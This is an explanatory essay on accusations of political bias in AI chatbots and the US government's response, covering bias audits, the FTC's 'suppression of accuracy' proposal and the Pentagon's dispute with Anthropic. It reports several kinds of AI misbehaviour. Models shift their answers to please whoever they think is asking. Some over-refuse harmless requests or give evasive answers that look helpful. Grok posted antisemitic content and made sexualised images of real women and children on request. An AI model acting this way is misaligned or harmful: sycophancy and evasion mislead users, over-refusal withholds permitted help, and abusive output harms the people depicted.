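In June 2026 the Washington Post put the questions from the Westwood study to newer models, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports figures of 70% for DeepSeek, 43% for Claude and 40% for Grok. Gemini, made by the company behind the Nazi-uniform pictures, was by far the most balanced model in the test, at 7%.

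A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the experiment on two of the models, changing the conditions one at a time. Without the word limit, the share of OpenAI's answers that gave only the left's arguments fell from about 80% to 62%. Without any of the newspaper's style instructions, it fell to 34%. The author then dropped questions where one option had little support even in its own party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and the share fell to 15.8%. The share for Claude fell from 38% to zero over the same steps.

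This seriously weakens the 80% figure, but some of the lean remained. When the author scored which side an answer favoured, rather than just whether it mentioned both, 72.6% of the OpenAI model's answers still showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of these preferences were mild.

Whether a chatbot seems slanted also depends on the country, since a model that seems left-wing in Texas may seem centrist in Sweden. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write more than 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. They compared the texts with the positions of the country's parties, which *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) describes as ranging from a left-wing party that wants an extensive welfare state to a nationalist one that wants restrictive immigration. The models favoured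 no single party and usually took positions near the middle, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception, differing from the others on migration, crime and gender. These results don't show that the other five would seem balanced to Americans.

In October 2026, the research team Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's model picked a major-party candidate, it picked the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. Both models could search the web, and *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that they searched differently and drew on different sources, so some of the gap may come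 from their sources. Convovo tested the versions that software developers use. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, so ordinary users would not have seen these picks.

### Why the results disagree

These methods measure different things. Giving a chatbot a quiz or telling it to pick a candidate forces a choice it might otherwise avoid. User ratings capture tone and emphasis, but depend on what the raters regard as neutral. Paired requests test whether the chatbot helps both sides equally. A chatbot could write equally good speeches for two candidates and still choose the same one every time it is made to pick. That is how an OpenAI model could score 89% for even-handedness in one test and a successor could pick Democrats 97% of the time in another.

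Small changes in a test's set-up also affect the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores shifted considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the format.

The chatbot's guess about who is asking may matter even more. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models survey questions and varied only how the asker introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers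 much less. When asked to guess what the unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Most models also guessed that the questioner was a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how chatbots tailor their answers to please a presumed professor. They accept that some of the shift probably occurred because chatbots treated "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. They don't dismiss the original lean, which appeared in all six models on three sets of questions. But a conservative who mentions his politics may get a chatbot that agrees with him much more than the published scores suggest, while someone who simply asks a question will probably get the default answer.

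### Where the slant comes from

A chatbot could pick up a slant from the text it learns from, from the people who rate its answers, or from rules its maker has written. To isolate the effect of the text, Rozado also tested five base models, which had been trained only to continue text from the internet. They scored close to the political centre, but so do random answers, and the models' answers were often incoherent. The software that sorted the answers matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time, and he called the result inconclusive. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a very mild left-leaning bias in base models on three other measures, and a clearer one in finished chatbots.

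Most of the slant therefore seems to appear, or at least become visible, during later training. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that models refined with human feedback tilted towards the opinions of liberal, educated and better-paid people. The raters' politics may not fully explain this. The LessWrong reply cites Fulay and colleagues, who found in 2024 that reward models trained only to favour true statements still tended to lean modestly left. The reply also suggests that chatbots defer to expert bodies, whose conclusions on climate or vaccines sound liberal in America.

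Another of its suggestions comes close to what the critics allege. Companies work hardest to stop racist output because it does them the most damage. In the training text, slurs and threats often appear alongside ordinary conservative opinions, so a model that learns to avoid slurs and threats may also become less likely to express those opinions. If this is right, content restrictions do cause political slant, though unintentionally. The author has not tested this hypothesis.

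Developers can slant a chatbot deliberately. Rozado made a right-wing version of an OpenAI model using about 32,000 snippets of text from conservative magazines, books and synthetic answers. The Decoder suspects something similar in Grok, which gave only the right-leaning side on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public views, but leaned left on many other topics. However, the best evidence against a general plot comes from the same newspaper test. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya chatbot on "conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. A left-leaning slant that appears even in a conservative product needs an explanation other than the politics of Google's or OpenAI's managers.

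### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a separate fault from slant, since a chatbot that turned down every political request would favor no side. Researchers measure it with harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest, a widely used set from 2023, has 250 of these questions and 200 unsafe requests. Without the unsafe requests, a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score.

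Chatbots seem to refuse political requests much less often than they used to. In Rozado's tests around the start of 2024, GPT-4 failed to give a usable answer 33% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Instant 31%, mostly because they responded that they had no political preferences. In Anthropic's test of late 2025, its two Claude models refused 3% and 5% of requests, Grok 4 almost none, and Llama 4 9%, the highest rate among the six models. The two tests are not directly comparable because Rozado demanded the chatbots' own opinions, while Anthropic mostly requested essays, stories and analysis, which are easier to provide without taking sides.

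Counting refusals also misses answers that politely evade the request. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Some refusals are also reasonable. When told to name a candidate in the Convovo study, OpenAI's model refused 22% of the time and Grok 26%, and many people would prefer that both refuse every time.

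### Grok and looser rules

Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, comes closest to a test of what the critics want. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. In early July 2025, xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that the new version told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them.

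On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people.

Critics of content restrictions can fairly object that the July incident didn't test their position, because xAI had done more than remove a restriction. It had also told Grok to be blunt and to imitate the people it was talking to, some of whom were extremists. In Anthropic's test four months later, Grok 4 refused almost nothing and treated the two sides about as fairly as any model, so a company can evidently allow political argument without getting Nazi propaganda. But the July incident did show that a few sentences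 of instruction can bring out the abuse a model has absorbed from the internet, and nobody at xAI caught the problem before the public did.

The second failure harmed people more directly. Around the start of 2026, users of X began replying to photographs of women, and in some cases children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily cut off access to Grok, and regulators in Britain and elsewhere opened investigations.

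This is much stronger evidence for keeping some restrictions. Telling a rude joke to an adult who asked for one harms nobody, but these pictures humiliated people who had never asked Grok for anything. Banning such pictures also doesn't require anyone to decide which political opinions are acceptable. In his essay, even Andreessen accepts limits on child pornography, and in May 2025 Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

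## How did the complaint become United States government policy?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump kept his campaign promise to revoke Biden's AI order, including its safety-testing requirement. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which committed the government to strengthening America's lead in AI and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, without distinguishing between rules on discrimination and tests for weapons risks.

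Vice President JD Vance took the message to an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black. He also advised people to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, which is Andreessen's point about bootleggers.

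Vance said that stopping a predator from preying on a child online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He did not draw a similar distinction between policing opinions and testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Renaming the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the federal body that did such testing. In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the list of expected skills and tasks and prioritized "reducing ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

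The charge was odd because the institute had no power to censor anyone. It published guidance and tested models that companies had agreed to share. Lutnick also kept much of its work. He told the new centre to continue making voluntary testing agreements with companies and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government was therefore still working on catastrophic risks, although Lutnick had announced this work with a complaint about censorship.

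### "Preventing Woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because, according to the order, its makers had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. The model is plainly Gemini, though the order does not name it. The description of the result is fair, but the order omits Google's explanation of the mistake. Another example is a chatbot's response that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

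The order sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

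The order is milder than its title suggests, since it covers only government purchases. In it, Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. The White House budget office's procurement memo of December 2025, M-26-04, relies mostly on paperwork of this kind. It tells agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to collect material such as model documentation and acceptable-use policies.

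The order's requirement of "neutrality" is a problem. Its examples of bias all come from the left and include ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". These ideas are contested, but they are also subjects of ordinary academic research, and a model that follows the evidence on them could violate the second principle while obeying the first. Even so, three advocacy groups that oppose the administration's wider policy accept that this order may be lawful. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026) concedes that a government may generally choose what speech it buys.

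### Colorado and the December order

In December 2025, Trump turned to the private market with Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI laws. The order singled out a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, and suggested that the law might force models to produce false results. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to explain how the federal ban on deception applies when a state requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

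PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the events that followed. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination. A federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a version that takes effect in January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC believes the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

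Colorado's law is about safety in the sense of fairness, and was written for decisions about people, not for what a chatbot may say about politics. The administration connects the two by arguing that a developer who fears liability for a customer's biased decisions will change what the model says. That could happen. If a lender used a model to predict which applicants would repay, and the developer adjusted the predictions until approval rates matched across racial groups, the lender would get a less accurate forecast. But correcting a bias can also make a system more accurate. The health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients because it predicted medical spending instead of illness, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

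### The FTC's proposal

The FTC answered Trump's instruction on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, which the commissioners approved 2–0. The agency's earlier AI cases had mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do (Inside Privacy, 2026), but its new legal theory concerns how a company designs its model.

The FTC's reasoning begins with advertising. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows. It quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It also argues that people rely on these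 promises, citing a figure that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them.

On this view, a company therefore breaks its promise if it secretly steers the model towards some other goal. The law firm Spencer Fane gives the agency's examples in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026): adjusting facts to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The company's motive does not matter, but honest errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as breaking the promise.

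The last step concerns state law. Since motive is irrelevant, a company cannot excuse hidden steering by saying that Colorado law required it. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* quotes the FTC's complaint that the Colorado law makes companies avoid output that "might lead to disparate impacts", even when the impact comes from how a customer uses that output. The FTC adds that a state law requiring deception conflicts with federal law and is invalid to that extent, which lawyers call implied preemption.

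A company may steer its model as it likes without deceiving users if it clearly and prominently tells them it is doing so. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the more surprising the steering, the more prominent the notice must be.

The public had until 31 July to comment on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal. Even a final version would not have the force of law. It would describe the cases the agency expects to bring, and a court would have to decide whether the agency's legal theory was right.

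### The case for it

A company that sells a chatbot as accurate and secretly trains it to misstate facts has cheated its customers. This is true whether the hidden goal is racial equity or promoting the owner's conservative opinions, so the principle could apply to Grok as easily as to Gemini. It would also be somewhat relevant to Google's undisclosed tuning of Gemini's pictures. Companies could fix the problem by being open about how they train their models, without changing the models' opinions.

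Bilal Sayyed, a lawyer who filed comments through the think tank TechFreedom, accepts much of this. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls the underlying concern "genuine" and agrees with the agency on motive, fine print and honest errors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state anti-discrimination bills threaten the free speech of developers and users, but questions the agency's authority to step in. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wants the agency to go further. FDD (2026), in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, asks it to make companies tell users when an answer relies on the state media of hostile governments.

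### The case against it

Sayyed thinks the FTC has not shown that companies promised consumers anything so definite. "Meet your thinking partner" is the kind of vague boast the agency normally ignores. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. They might well expect a balance between accuracy, legality, tone and safety, and the FTC itself concedes that models pursue several goals at once. Its only evidence that companies are training models to distort facts is a news story about one employee's remarks.

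He also identifies a flaw in the argument about state law. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey both Colorado and the FTC by changing its model and disclosing the change. The two requirements then don't conflict, so there is no reason to override the state law. This seems right, and it defeats the part of the proposal that Trump's December order focused on most.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) make a broader free-speech objection. They argue that accuracy is a sensible standard for a single fact but not for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, because developers have to choose what a model learns from and which answers it should prefer, so there is no neutral version to go back to. The groups compare these choices to a newspaper's. Few people would call it consumer protection if an agency told newspapers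 that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its coverage or print a warning. The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. The comparison is imperfect, because *Moody* was about social media feeds and the Court has yet to decide how far the ruling applies to AI output.

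The FTC faced a similar question about a news outlet in 2004, when it declined to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman thought the First Amendment left the public to judge whether the slogan was accurate. Keith Fentonmiller recalls the episode in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) and adds the difficult case of Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic outlook but also claims to tell the truth. An agency applying the proposal would have to decide whether those two statements contradict each other.

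Some of the critics are the administration's natural allies. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) supports federal action against the growing patchwork of state AI laws and counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. But it rejects what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines. Anyone who worried about officials pressuring social media companies also has reason to worry about the FTC having this power over chatbots.

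The disclosure remedy does not remove the problem, because the company would have to state that it puts some other goal ahead of what users expect. A developer that thinks its model is fair would have to admit something it denies. The three groups would prefer a requirement to publish plain facts, such as the system prompt. Gemini's users would have learned more from the prompt than from a general warning about ideology, at least if it contained the instruction to vary people's race.

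### Which restrictions did the FTC exempt?

According to Sayyed, footnote 40 of the proposal exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. The FTC therefore separates some safety measures from ideology. In its view, a chatbot may be deceptive if it is secretly designed for equity, but not if it refuses to help with a cyberattack.

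Sayyed objects that this division does not follow from the agency's theory, though most people would probably accept it. Someone whose request meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. He thinks the agency needs evidence that consumers expect one kind of steering and not the other. The exemption is also narrower than it looks. Much of the scientific information that could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen is legal to publish, so a filter that withholds it may not fit either category. A company could reply that its customers expect such a filter, and it would probably win, but under the proposal it would have to make that argument.

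### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department gave "woke" a much wider meaning. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military wanted AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", and that its AI "will not be woke". He was describing limits on what the military may do with a model as ideological.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and wrote that the country would never allow a "radical left, woke company" to dictate how its military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and declared it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

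Trump called Anthropic "woke", and Hegseth had already used the word for AI with limits on military use. Anthropic's two limits concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not diversity, offensive language or what a chatbot tells the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon made a serious argument in reply, that elected governments rather than their suppliers should decide which lawful operations to carry out. That argument applies equally to a contractor with conservative objections and does not depend on whether the company is "woke".

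The government's conduct also makes it hard to believe that its ideological objection was to the limits themselves. OpenAI took over the work within hours, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory writes that the military was still using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran a week after the ban. Gregory argues that the "woke" label makes ordinary protections politically difficult to keep. He cites the July 2025 order, which is weak evidence because it is about diversity and allows exceptions for national security systems. Hegseth's speech is much better evidence for the same conclusion.

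In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. The judge called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism, although the officials who imposed them had campaigned against censorship. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

### Do officials now separate the senses of safety?

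The administration's working documents often distinguish between restrictions on content and protections against dangerous AI. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk. It also asked the government's renamed AI testing centre to evaluate advanced models for national security dangers, including bioweapons, and called for research into keeping AI systems under control.

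Political attacks on particular companies are less careful to separate complaints about safety warnings from complaints about political content. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to an Anthropic co-founder's essay about the dangers of advanced AI by accusing the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Within days he also accused it of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through states such as California. The two accusations are independent, since the first is about exaggerating catastrophe for profit and the second is about political content.

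By autumn 2026 the FTC was pressing companies about safety failures as well as ideology. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This is compatible with the July proposal, since a company can mislead customers about its product's safety as well as its neutrality. But it puts developers in an uncomfortable position, because the same agency may question both the safeguards they add and the ones they lack.

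Republican voters do not seem to regard safety rules as censorship. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Gallup did not define "safety" in the question, which also covered data security, something hardly anyone opposes, so the result does not show how many of those Republicans would support limits on what a chatbot may say.
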